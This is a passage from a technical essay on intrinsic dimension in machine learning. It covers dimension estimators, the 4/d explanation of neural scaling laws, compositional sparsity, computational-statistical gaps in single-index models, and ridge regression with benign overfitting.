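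High dimension can also make classes easier to separate. In *Relative Intrinsic Dimensionality Is Intrinsic to Learning*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) consider two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1, with centres 0.5 apart. The best flat boundary classifies about 63% of cases correctly in one dimension and nearly all of them in 1,000 dimensions, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre. A learner who doesn't know where the centres are would still have to find the boundary, which gets harder as dimensions are added. Sutton and colleagues conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for separating classes, and they propose a definition of intrinsic dimension that measures separability directly.

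For language models, researchers usually measure the internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 openly available models and recorded the state at the last word-piece of each prompt. The states have 768 to 4,096 coordinates, but the estimated dimension mostly lay between 5 and 37. For the outputs that each layer adds to the running state, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The peak often came just before the layer at which the correct answer could be read off. They describe this link as a correlation and warn that the estimators are noisy.

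*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026), a preprint from the company Scrivly.AI, covers more than 25,000 chains of reasoning about law, science, code and mathematics, written by Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Levina–Bickel estimate of the local dimension of the models' internal states was about 20 to 25 for every subject and both model sizes. PCA needed between 235 and 501 directions to capture 95% of the variation, as expected if the states lie on a strongly curved surface. Anderson also reports that, for legal reasoning, the ratio of the PCA dimension to the local one fell from about 10 in the small model to about 1 in the large one. This doesn't fit the other figures, since the large model's 274 directions are still about 11 times 25. The method also has a problem, because the estimator assumes independent points and successive states in one chain are not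 independent.

### The 4/d account of scaling laws

If the estimates are right, they should predict something other than themselves. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that they predict how fast neural networks improve with size. The loss of a well-trained network, its average prediction error, typically falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

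$$L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters with the exponent of about 0.076 found for language models in 2020, and four times as many with the exponent of 0.5 found for some image classifiers.

Sharma and Kaplan explain α with a counting argument. If a d-dimensional surface is divided into N cells of side r, N is about r^(-d). A common type of network computes functions made of flat pieces, and a flat piece misses a smooth function by about r² within its cell. The squared error is then about r⁴, which is N^(-4/d), so α is about 4/d. The loss can fall faster if the function is simpler than a generic smooth one, so the prediction is strictly that α is at least 4/d.

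They tested this with pairs of networks. A randomly initialized "teacher" computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and "students" of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited data. The dimension measured in the students' last hidden layer matched 4/α closely. When they changed the loss from the squared error to the p-th power of the error, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as predicted. They also added the outputs of two teachers with separate inputs and dimensions of about 3 and 5.3. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the larger one, because a student can learn the two functions separately. Results from small image classifiers also agreed with the formula, although overfitting made their exponents harder to measure.

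The two figures did not match for GPT-2, an early language model. Its exponent implied a dimension of 53, but the measured dimension of its later layers was at least 90. This satisfies the inequality, but the test is weak because any dimension above 53 would have passed. When Sharma and Kaplan measured the states within a single passage of 1,024 word-pieces, the estimate dropped to about 7. The much lower figures that Joshi and colleagues report therefore probably reflect their narrow range of prompts as well as the models themselves.

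Later experiments that control the dimension support the idea. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) built artificial surfaces of known dimension and curvature and approximated their points with sparse autoencoders, which represent each point as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error shrank as the dictionary grew, and curvature alone 9%. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) attributes the exponents to the data's dimension d when the limit on performance is how finely a network can resolve the data. It also reports that merging classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, so the networks may be learning the shape of the inputs more than the task.

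The account is much less secure for language. An exponent fixes only the ratio of smoothness s to dimension d. Sharma and Kaplan assume s = 2 and get d = 53 from α = 0.076, but with s = 1 the same exponent gives d = 26. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) reports accurate predictions of language-model scaling from the estimated dimension, but it assumes s = 1 and says that a better estimate of smoothness should improve the predictions. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds another unknown, because the exponent also rises with how often a network reuses the same parameters.

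Researchers don't agree on α either. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) converts published exponents into dimensions, assuming s = 1. It gets 26.3 from the 2020 language-model study by Kaplan and colleagues, and about 5.7 from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which gave larger models more data. It treats such numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates. The value of α also depends on how much of the loss is considered unavoidable. For example, the loss might fall from 4 to 3 to 2.5 as a model grows tenfold and then tenfold again. If 2 of that loss is unavoidable, the remainder halves at each step, so α is 0.30 and 4/α is 13. If none of the loss is unavoidable, α is about 0.10 and 4/α is about 39. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that the Chinchilla exponent is not relevant to today's large datasets and defends 4/d as a lower bound.

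Other explanations of the exponents don't involve a surface. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, say that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of any modern language model. They use two measurable properties of the training text to compute how the loss falls as the amount of text grows. These are how quickly the correlation between two word-pieces fades with distance, and how quickly the next word-piece becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, and it matched models that they trained from scratch on two collections of text. For scaling with a network's width m, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a theory by Liu and colleagues in which networks store more features than they have dimensions. The features then overlap, and the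 interference between them makes the loss fall as 1/m. The exponent fitted to real language models was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

The teacher-student experiments are good evidence that networks can exploit a low dimension d, but the exponents of language models do not measure d.

### The scale of the measurement

Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a flat plane and added a little noise in 20 other directions. When they estimated the dimension from random subsets of about 1,000 points, they got 2. With more points the estimate rose, because the nearest neighbours were so close together that the noise affected the distances between them. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a plateau. The estimate of 13.4 for handwritten 2s comes from a plateau at 300 to 500 images, and using all 1,032 would have given a higher one.

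In particle physics, the estimated dimension depends even more clearly on scale. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (Greif, 2026) describes data on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. At a large enough scale, the whole dataset looks like a single point, which has dimension zero, and the estimated dimension rises as the scale shrinks. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced an estimator called Gride that makes such changes easier to follow. Gride compares the distances to farther neighbours than TwoNN does, such as the second and the fourth, and is less sensitive to noise.

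Because the measured dimension can change with scale, a dataset may not have a single dimension, but this is less of a problem for studying prediction. A nearest-neighbour method with n examples can't resolve structure much finer than the distance between them, so its accuracy depends on the dimension at that distance, and finer noise acts as ordinary measurement error.

### Why the estimates are not the true dimension

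The estimators fail for a different reason in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, spread 5,000 points evenly through balls of known dimension and applied TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel method. Both methods underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the dimension increased. Sharma and Kaplan had already found the estimates fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions.

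The estimators have the same problem as nearest-neighbour prediction, because even the closest points are far apart in a high-dimensional space. The region around each point is then nearly as large as the whole dataset, so the assumption that density is even inside it fails. The ratios of neighbour distances also become hard to tell apart, since in 100 dimensions the second neighbour is typically only 0.7% farther away than the first.

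Researchers often treat the estimates as lower bounds, so an estimate of 37 in a 4,096-dimensional space doesn't establish that the true dimension is small. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the bias isn't consistent, so the estimates can't reliably be used to compare one layer with another either.

Their proof concerns Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor L. Most neural network layers are Lipschitz, and so is the attention mechanism in language models as long as its inputs stay within bounds. Both estimators are meant to measure the pointwise dimension, the power d such that the probability inside a ball of radius r shrinks like r^d as r goes to zero. A Lipschitz layer f maps every point within r of x to within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. Multiplying the radius by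 a constant doesn't change the power, so the probability around f(x) shrinks no faster than r^d. A Lipschitz layer therefore can't raise the dimension, though it can lower it by flattening the data.

But the estimates rise through the early layers of both image classifiers and language models. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, all the neighbour distances grow by similar amounts from layer to layer, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and so raises the estimates. For example, if the typical first and second neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, the median shortcut gives a dimension of 1. Adding 10 to both distances raises it to 8. The estimates also closely follow an entropy measure of how evenly the variation spreads over perpendicular directions, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting them as such a measure.

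Their theorem, however, concerns the limit of very small balls, while the estimates are made at the distances between actual data points. A sheet of card 0.1 mm thick is strictly three-dimensional, but points scattered through it a centimetre apart look two-dimensional. A layer that multiplied the thickness by 100 would make them look three-dimensional without raising the true dimension. The rising estimates could therefore reflect a real change at the scale of the sample.

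The strict definition is of little use for language. A model has a finite vocabulary, so it has only countably many possible prompts and internal states. Schulte and Rügamer point out that such a set has dimension zero. This is true of every language model, whether or not its states have any structure that could help prediction.

### Token embeddings and unions of manifolds

Nearest-neighbour estimators return a number even when the data do not lie on a surface. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) studies networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The exact solution is a finite set of points related by a symmetry, so it has no intrinsic dimension. Estimators still give a plausible value if the points are slightly perturbed. A separate test is needed to determine whether a surface exists.

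Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, ran such a test on language models. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and its embedding is the vector the model uses to represent it before any processing. If the embeddings lay on a smooth surface, the number of neighbours within a given distance of a token would grow in a regular way. Robinson and colleagues tested this hypothesis around one token at a time and rejected it for many tokens in several models, including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In one model, they rejected it for tokens including "Georgia", "Vladimir" and "Insert", with p-values below 0.0005. A smooth surface with noise around it didn't fit either.

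Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, replies that we should examine a model's contextual states instead of its raw embeddings. From the first layer onwards, these states depend on the preceding words, and Mabrok proposes that they lie on a smooth surface. Across six models, the states' estimated dimension was 1 to 3% of the number of coordinates, and curvature measurements were consistent with smoothness. The proposal may well be right, since context can vary far more gradually than a list of separate words. But the estimated dimensions only weakly support it, because the estimators assume a locally smooth surface.

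The data could also lie on several separate surfaces. For example, there may be no series of equally natural photographs that gradually turns a dog into a teapot. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2023 that images of different classes seem to lie on disconnected surfaces, whose estimated dimensions differ. A single dimension estimate for all the surfaces together can be badly misleading. If half of the points lie on a curve and half on a 20-dimensional surface, the logarithms of the TwoNN ratios average (1 + 1/20)/2 = 0.525, and the estimate is 1.9, although most of the difficulty of learning would come from the 20-dimensional half. Separating the classes doesn't correct the estimates across layers, though. Schulte and Rügamer's proof applies to each surface separately, yet their estimates for single classes of ImageNet pictures still rose in the early layers.

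### Compressing any finite sample

A dataset can also seem low-dimensional simply because it is finite. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, a linear map can send any n points, however many coordinates they have, into a space of k dimensions while changing every squared distance by at most a fraction ε, provided that

$$k > \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}$$

The bound on k doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions. A random projection to k dimensions changes the squared distance between a given pair of points by more than a fraction ε with probability at most 2exp(−k(ε²/2 − ε³/3)/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so when k exceeds the bound, the probability that at least one squared distance changes by more than ε is below 1. Some projection must therefore preserve all the squared distances to within a fraction ε.

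With ε = 0.2, about 2,100 dimensions are enough for 10,000 points and about 3,200 for a million. This is true even if the points are pure noise in a billion dimensions, so an analyst who compresses 10,000 records into 2,100 coordinates with little distortion learns nothing about the process that produced them.

The lemma can't explain estimates of 20 or 40, which are far below the number of dimensions it guarantees to be enough for samples of this size. It also doesn't preserve distances closely enough to determine the ratios that TwoNN uses. It allows distances to change by 20%, but in 100 dimensions the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours differ by only 0.7%. A larger sample helps to show whether a low dimension comes from structure in the data or only from the sample being finite. The number of dimensions needed to roughly preserve distances keeps growing with log n for points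 without structure, but levels off for points on a fixed smooth surface of limited size.

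## Low-dimensional structure in the function rather than in the data

Guarantees for data near a surface stop helping when the inputs fill all D dimensions. If the hospital's 10,000 measurements were independent of one another, the patients would spread through the whole 10,000-dimensional space, and there would be no surface to find. Prediction could still be easy if blood pressure depended only on measurement 7, however widely the other 9,999 varied. The simple structure would then lie in the function f, which can be simple in several ways that require very different numbers of examples.

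### A few relevant variables

The simplest case is a function that depends on only k of the D variables, as the bet on sparsity assumes. For a linear rule, the number of examples needed grows like k log D, so with five relevant variables, going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the number needed by only about half.

A nonlinear rule takes more examples to learn, because the analyst must also learn its shape. Suppose a yes-or-no rule depends on five of 10,000 yes-or-no measurements. Specifying the five takes about 60 bits, and listing the answer for each of their 32 combinations takes 32 more. By the counting argument for short descriptions, about 6,700 noise-free examples are enough to guarantee an error below 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, a rule that depends on k of D such measurements takes about k log₂ D + 2^k bits to describe. Irrelevant measurements add little to this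 length, because D enters only through the logarithm. The curse of dimensionality still applies to the relevant ones, since each doubles the list of answers, which takes about a million bits when k = 20.

This count ignores the computing time needed to check every set of five measurements, and only some rules allow a shortcut like the lasso's.

### A few combinations of variables

A risk score might add up 1,000 measurements, each with its own weight, and the risk of a stroke might rise steeply once the score passes some level. Every measurement matters, so the rule isn't sparse, but one number determines the risk. Statisticians call this a single-index model. A multi-index model has r such weighted sums:

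$$f(x) = g(w_1\cdot x,\; w_2\cdot x,\; \dots,\; w_r\cdot x)$$

Here each w is a list of D weights that defines a direction in input space, and g is an unknown function of r variables.

The main difficulty is finding the directions. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues show in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) that when the D inputs are independent and normally distributed, an exhaustive search can find a single direction to within ε using on the order of D/ε² examples. With 1,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000 examples. Once the analyst knows the r directions, r weighted sums can replace the 1,000 inputs, which leaves a problem in r variables.

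Even the dependence on D can disappear if the predictor doesn't have to be right about borderline cases. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, study yes-or-no rules that depend on a few directions, with inputs inside a ball of radius 1. They compare the learner's error with the lowest error any such rule gets when the inputs are randomly shifted a little, which raises the error of rules whose boundaries run close to many data points. The number of examples then depends on the number of directions, the size of the shifts, the accuracy and the complexity of the boundary, but not on D. The perceptron's guarantee for one flat boundary with a wide margin doesn't depend on D either, and this result extends it to regions with several flat sides and to curved ones.

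### Polynomials of low degree

A polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 variables has 501,501 coefficients: one constant, 1,000 linear terms, and 500,500 squares and products. Least squares can fit them by treating each term as a separate variable. With n examples, its excess error on the training inputs is 501,501/n times the noise variance, so 50 million examples reduce it to about 1% of the noise variance.

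Such a function need not be low-dimensional in any ordinary sense. All 1,000 variables can matter, every pair can interact, and there may be no smaller set of weighted sums that determines the outcome. Describing the function takes half a million numbers, which is few only compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ needed for an arbitrary function of 1,000 yes-or-no variables. Step 5 of the argument, which infers a few degrees of freedom from successful learning, therefore depends on what counts as few. Learning an accurate predictor from 100 examples requires a much tighter restriction on the function than learning one from 50 million.

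The number of coefficients grows roughly as D^q/q! with the degree q, and reaches about 8 × 10¹² for degree 5 in 1,000 variables. Far fewer examples can be enough if only a few terms matter. *Towards optimal sampling for learning sparse approximations in high dimensions* (Adcock, Cardenas and colleagues, 2022) reviews the case where f is close to a sum of s functions from a long list, such as the terms of a polynomial. If the analyst knows which s functions matter, about s log s examples are enough. Otherwise the number is s times a few logarithmic factors, one of which involves the length of the list. If only 20 of the 501,501 terms of a quadratic in 1,000 variables matter, 20 × ln(501,501) is about 260, although the remaining factors and constants raise the actual number.

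These numbers are for well-chosen inputs. Adcock and colleagues give examples in which drawing the inputs from their natural distribution takes far more data. A hospital can't choose its patients' measurements the way an engineer can choose the settings of a simulation.

### Functions built from small steps

A function of many variables can also be the result of many small steps. A computation might combine measurements 1 and 2 into one number and measurements 3 and 4 into another, then combine the two results, and so on. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, analysed functions of this type:

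$$f = g_q \circ g_{q-1} \circ \dots \circ g_0$$

The circles mean that the output of each step is the input of the next. A step can produce many numbers, but each one depends on at most t_i of the numbers from the step before, through a function of smoothness s_i. Schmidt-Hieber proved that suitable deep networks achieve, up to logarithmic factors, a squared error of order

$$\max_i\; n^{-2s_i^*/(2s_i^*+t_i)}, \qquad s_i^* = s_i \prod_{\ell>i}\min(s_\ell,1)$$

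and that, under a mild condition on the steps, no method can do better in the worst case. This is Stone's rate with t_i in place of D, and the slowest step determines the result.

Suppose 1,024 variables feed a ten-level tree of 1,023 two-input functions that outputs a single number. If every function has smoothness 2, the squared error falls as n^(-2/3) with n examples, the same rate as for one smooth function of two variables. With constants set to 1, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes 1,000 examples, compared with 10⁵¹⁴ for an arbitrary function of 1,024 variables with the same smoothness.

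The tree matches a two-variable problem only in the exponent. The constants in the theorem depend on the number of steps and variables, and Schmidt-Hieber doesn't compute them. If the errors of the 1,023 functions added up, reaching a total error of 0.01 would take about 33 million examples, which is still feasible. It would take more if later steps magnified the errors of earlier ones.

Because of the product in the formula for s_i*, the steps must have few inputs and also be reasonably smooth. A step with smoothness below 1, such as a square root near zero, reduces the effective smoothness of every step before it. If all ten levels had smoothness 1/2, the first level's effective smoothness would be 1/1,024, and halving the error would take 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many examples.

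Several familiar models are special cases, including additive models, in which f is a sum of one-variable functions. Their rate is the one for a single variable because addition is perfectly smooth. The method also has to suit the structure. Schmidt-Hieber shows that, for functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_D) with h rough (smoothness at most 1), estimators based on wavelets suffer the full curse of dimensionality. With 20 variables, smoothness 1 and a million examples, the rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, are 0.28 for wavelets and 0.0001 for deep networks.

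As with Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem, the guarantee covers a network that nearly minimizes the training error, which ordinary training may not find.

### Every efficient program qualifies

Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his co-authors have proposed a reason why real targets should consist of small steps. They call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of functions that each take a small, fixed number of inputs, and if the number of these functions grows no faster than some fixed power of D. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper Poggio co-wrote, prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property. The latest version of the argument is Poggio (2025), *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author. It goes as follows:

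1. Fix the number of digits in the inputs and the output, and suppose a program computes f in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the number of digits.
2. Run the program on a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each step depends only on the machine's internal state and a few symbols.
3. Write out all the steps as a circuit of yes-or-no gates. Each gate has at most three inputs, and the circuit is not much larger than the running time.
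4. Replace each gate with a small neural network that computes the same thing.

The result is a deep network of manageable size that approximates f to the chosen precision. Poggio and his co-authors use this to explain why deep networks can represent functions that would need exponentially many parameters in a network with a single hidden layer.

The argument is convincing about which functions deep networks can represent, but we learn much less from it about the targets. Danhofer and colleagues describe compositional sparsity as "not very restrictive". Any predictor that runs on a computer is an efficient program, including a lookup table of a million patients. So whenever a predictor is accurate, the truth is close to a compositionally sparse function, even if nobody learned the predictor from data. We can't tell from this whether the function has few steps or many, or which inputs belong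 together.

Compositional sparsity limits the number of examples needed in principle. A circuit with a million three-input gates takes about 68 million bits to describe, so about five billion noise-free examples would be enough to learn such a rule to within 1% error. But nobody can search all the circuits of that size, and pseudorandom functions, which no feasible method can learn, are compositionally sparse too. Danhofer and colleagues accept this and conclude that compositional sparsity doesn't guarantee learnability.

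The argument also does not establish Schmidt-Hieber's fast rate. His theorem assumes a fixed number of smooth steps, whereas a circuit can have thousands of levels, and its gates jump between yes and no. Smoothing the jumps gives functions with very large derivatives, which make the constants in the rate large.

Danhofer and colleagues point out that learning becomes much easier if the data include the intermediate results. A gate with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight cases, and if they are equally common, about 40 examples will probably cover them all. The analyst still has to know or find out which three inputs feed the gate. They suggest that language models benefit from text that works through a problem step by step partly because it includes intermediate results. Knowledge of which small steps make up the function can also be built into the network. Convolutional networks, for example,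 combine only neighbouring pixels in each step.

### Enough data but not enough computation

An algorithm can also fail to find a function that the data determine even when the function is much simpler than a pseudorandom one. For example, a single-index model has only about D unknown weights, but gradient descent can need far more than D examples to find them.

Suppose the inputs are independent and normal, and let z be the hidden weighted sum, scaled to have variance 1. The difficulty depends on the information exponent k, which is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial in z that correlates with the outcome. The Hermite polynomials are a standard series that begins z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If the outcome is z³, the exponent is 1, because z³ increases with z. If the outcome is z³ − 3z, the exponent is 3, because the outcome is uncorrelated with both z and z² − 1.

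Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, give a short calculation of what this costs. Gradient descent starts from a random direction, whose overlap with the hidden one is about 1/√D, or 0.03 for 1,000 variables. The average gradient points toward the hidden direction with a strength proportional to the overlap to the power k − 1. The gradient from a single example has a length of about √D, nearly all of it in irrelevant directions, and averaging n examples reduces this noise to about √(D/n). The averaged gradient is a better guide than the random starting point only if

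$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\right)^{k-1}\sqrt{\frac{n}{D}} \;>\; \frac{1}{\sqrt D}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n > D^{\,k-1}$$

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, had proved that this is essentially the right number for k ≥ 3 when training uses each example once. The number is about D for k = 1 and about D log D for k = 2. They also showed that for k ≥ 2, almost all the data go into the initial search, while the overlap is still tiny.

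The information exponent is not a basic limit on training by gradient descent, although many researchers took it for one. Suppose the outcome is z³ − 3z, without noise. It exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, which happens in about 2.3% of cases, so an analyst can keep only the examples with outcomes above 2 and average their inputs. With 1,000 variables, 44,000 examples leave about 1,000 to average, and the average has an overlap of about 0.92 with the hidden direction. Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka proved in 2020 that a method based on such thresholds learns any polynomial of one hidden sum from about D examples, up to logarithmic factors.

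Gradient descent can do something similar without an explicit transformation of the outcome. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, proved that a two-layer network matches this number if training uses the same examples more than once. The first update adds a multiple of the outcome times the input to the weights. When the second update processes the same example, what enters the neuron already includes the outcome, so the neuron's nonlinearity transforms it. In their experiment with z³ − 3z, repeated training on the same data reached a low error with roughly D examples, while a single pass failed to find the direction even with far more.

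The table compares methods for learning z³ − 3z with 1,000 variables, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last row covers kernel methods, which cannot adapt to the hidden direction and need about D^q examples for a polynomial of degree q.

| Method | Examples needed | With D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | D | 10³ |
| Gradient descent that reuses examples | D | 10³ |
| Gradient descent with one pass | D² | 10⁶ |
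| Fixed kernel | D³ | 10⁹ |

Some gaps remain even when the method may transform the outcome first. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent, k*, as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the outcome can achieve. It is at most 2 for every polynomial. They show that when k* is at least 2, two broad families of efficient algorithms need on the order of D^(k*/2) examples, and they give an efficient method that succeeds with that many. For the outcome z² exp(−z²), k* is 4. Each outcome comes from one value of |z| below 1 and one above it, and these balance so that z² averages exactly 1 for every outcome. The fourth power of z is the first whose average depends on the outcome, so with 1,000 variables these algorithms need about a million examples instead of a thousand.

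Chen and colleagues designed a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that achieves this limit, up to logarithmic factors, and their simulations with z² exp(−z²) agree with it. If the hidden direction also has only k nonzero weights, with k much smaller than √D, the number of examples needed falls to about k^(k*). With ten nonzero weights out of 1,000, that is 10,000 examples instead of a million.

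Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, regard most functions with generative exponents above 2 as artificial, because a slight change to the function usually makes them easy. The main exception is rules that depend on whether a count is odd or even. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) takes a similar view. However, Defilippis and colleagues found that with less contrived functions, noise can make the best algorithms of a standard type need far more examples than an exhaustive search. For a function symmetric about zero, with a signal-to-noise ratio of λ, an exhaustive search needs about D/λ examples, while these algorithms can need D/λ². With λ = 0.01, that is 100 examples per variable against 10,000.

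### Finding the directions without a low-rank penalty

An analyst can recover the hidden directions from a predictor that does not yet predict well. In *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) fit an ordinary kernel method to inputs spread evenly over the corners of a cube, so the inputs themselves have no low-dimensional structure. They then measure how the fitted predictor changes around each training example. If the outcome depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, the predictor should change mainly along those directions. Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree 4 in D input variables, and its quadratic part already involves every hidden direction. Recovering the directions then takes slightly more than D² examples, while accurate prediction with the same kernel takes D⁴. With 100 variables,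 that is a little over 10,000 examples against 100 million. The analyst can then project the inputs onto the recovered directions and solve the prediction problem in those few dimensions.

Kernel methods can also learn the projection as part of the fit. Chen, Li and colleagues (*A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models*, 2023) multiply the inputs by a matrix U before applying kernel ridge regression, and choose U and the predictor together to minimize the usual penalized error. The penalty applies only to the predictor, and the objective does not explicitly favor a low-rank U, meaning one that keeps few directions. In one experiment, they generated 300 examples with 50 independent normal variables and an outcome that depended on two weighted sums of them. Across many penalty strengths, the fitted U usually had a rank of at most 2.

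They prove that with unlimited data, every best-fitting U discards all the irrelevant directions and, if the penalty is weak enough, keeps all the relevant ones. They also prove that with finite data, the probability that U has exactly the right rank approaches 1 as the sample grows.

The exact rank is surprising, because sampling noise would normally leave small nonzero weights on irrelevant directions. That doesn't happen here because the objective rises linearly as U starts to include an irrelevant direction. The function |u| behaves the same way near its minimum at u = 0, where it has a sharp corner. Adding a small disturbance such as 0.1u doesn't move that minimum, but adding 0.1u to u² moves its minimum from 0 to −0.05. The absolute values in the lasso penalty produce exact zeros for the same reason, but here the corner comes from the prediction problem itself.

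The theorem assumes that the irrelevant directions vary independently of the relevant ones, which is often untrue of real measurements. It also describes the best possible U, but a fitting algorithm might stop at another local minimum of the objective. The number of variables stays fixed while the sample grows, so the result doesn't give the number of examples needed when D is large.

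## Accurate prediction when many small effects matter

A method that looks for a few relevant variables or directions won't find them when every variable has a small effect. The bet on sparsity is to ignore such problems, on the grounds that no method does well on them. That reasoning is correct if the variables are unrelated to one another, but often wrong if they are correlated, as real variables usually are.

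### Where the bet holds

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 measurements are independent, equally variable and equally important, and blood pressure is exactly a weighted sum of them. The minimum-norm fit has the smallest sum of squared coefficients of all the weighted sums that fit the 100 patients perfectly. Ridge regression approaches this fit as the penalty shrinks to zero, and gradient descent on a linear model converges to it when started from zero.

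The 100 patients determine only the part of the coefficient vector that lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, and the minimum-norm fit sets the rest to zero. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the subspace is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average it contains a fraction n/D of the true vector's squared length, which is 1% here. The other 99% is lost, as Ayme and Loureiro's limit implies for such linear rules. Recovering half of the signal would take 5,000 patients.

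### Correlated variables and effective dimension

Measurements such as weight, waist size and body fat rise and fall together. Patients therefore differ a lot along some directions, which are combinations of measurements, and hardly at all along others, so the effective dimension can be far smaller than D. The effective dimension is the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + λ) over all directions, where the eigenvalue λ_i is the variation along the i-th strongest direction and λ is the ridge penalty. Ridge regression shrinks the estimated effect along each direction by multiplying it by that direction's term in the sum.

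Suppose the eigenvalues are λ_i = 1/i² and the penalty is 0.0001. The factor is 0.99 for the tenth direction, 0.5 for the hundredth and 0.01 for the thousandth. The factors sum to about 157, even with infinitely many directions.

Now let the outcome change by 1 for each unit of movement along each of these directions. If each measurement mixes many directions, essentially all the measurements have nonzero coefficients. The signal, meaning the variation in the outcome that the measurements account for, is 1.64. With 10,000 examples and noise of variance 1, ridge regression has an excess error of about 157/10,000, or 0.016. Half of it comes from noise and half from shrinking real effects. With only 100 examples, the best penalty is 0.01, the effective dimension falls to about 15, and the excess error is about 0.16. The hospital would lose about a tenth of the signal, compared with 99% if the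 measurements were unrelated to one another.

In the example, most of the signal lies in the strong directions, as Ayme and Loureiro's condition requires. If the outcome depended only on the thousandth direction, ridge regression with the penalty of 0.0001 would keep about 1% of the effect.

### How a fit can reproduce all the noise and still predict well

Ridge regression limits the damage from noise by shrinking its estimates. Neural networks often predict well even when they reproduce every noisy training label. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm fit can do the same. Their answer uses two ways of counting the directions that remain after the k strongest, which they call effective ranks:

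$$r_k=\frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}$$

If m equally strong directions remain, both ranks equal m. If the remaining directions are unequal, both are smaller than m, and r_k is the smaller of the two. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least some constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, fitting the noise adds an error of

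$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

as long as k* is well below n. Otherwise it adds at least a fixed fraction of σ².

For example, suppose there are 10,000 training examples, ten directions with eigenvalue 1 and a million directions with eigenvalue 0.0001. Each example's component in the weak directions has a squared length of about 100. The weak components of two different examples are almost perpendicular, with an inner product that is typically only 0.1 in size. To absorb an error e in one training outcome, the fit adds e/100 times that example's weak component to its coefficients. This changes the prediction for that example by e/100 × 100 = e, but changes the prediction for a new case by only about 0.001e. The changes from all 10,000 errors have random signs, so they add up to about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1 times the typical error. Squaring this gives 0.01σ², which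 is the n/R term in the formula. Estimating the effects of the ten strong directions adds 0.001σ².

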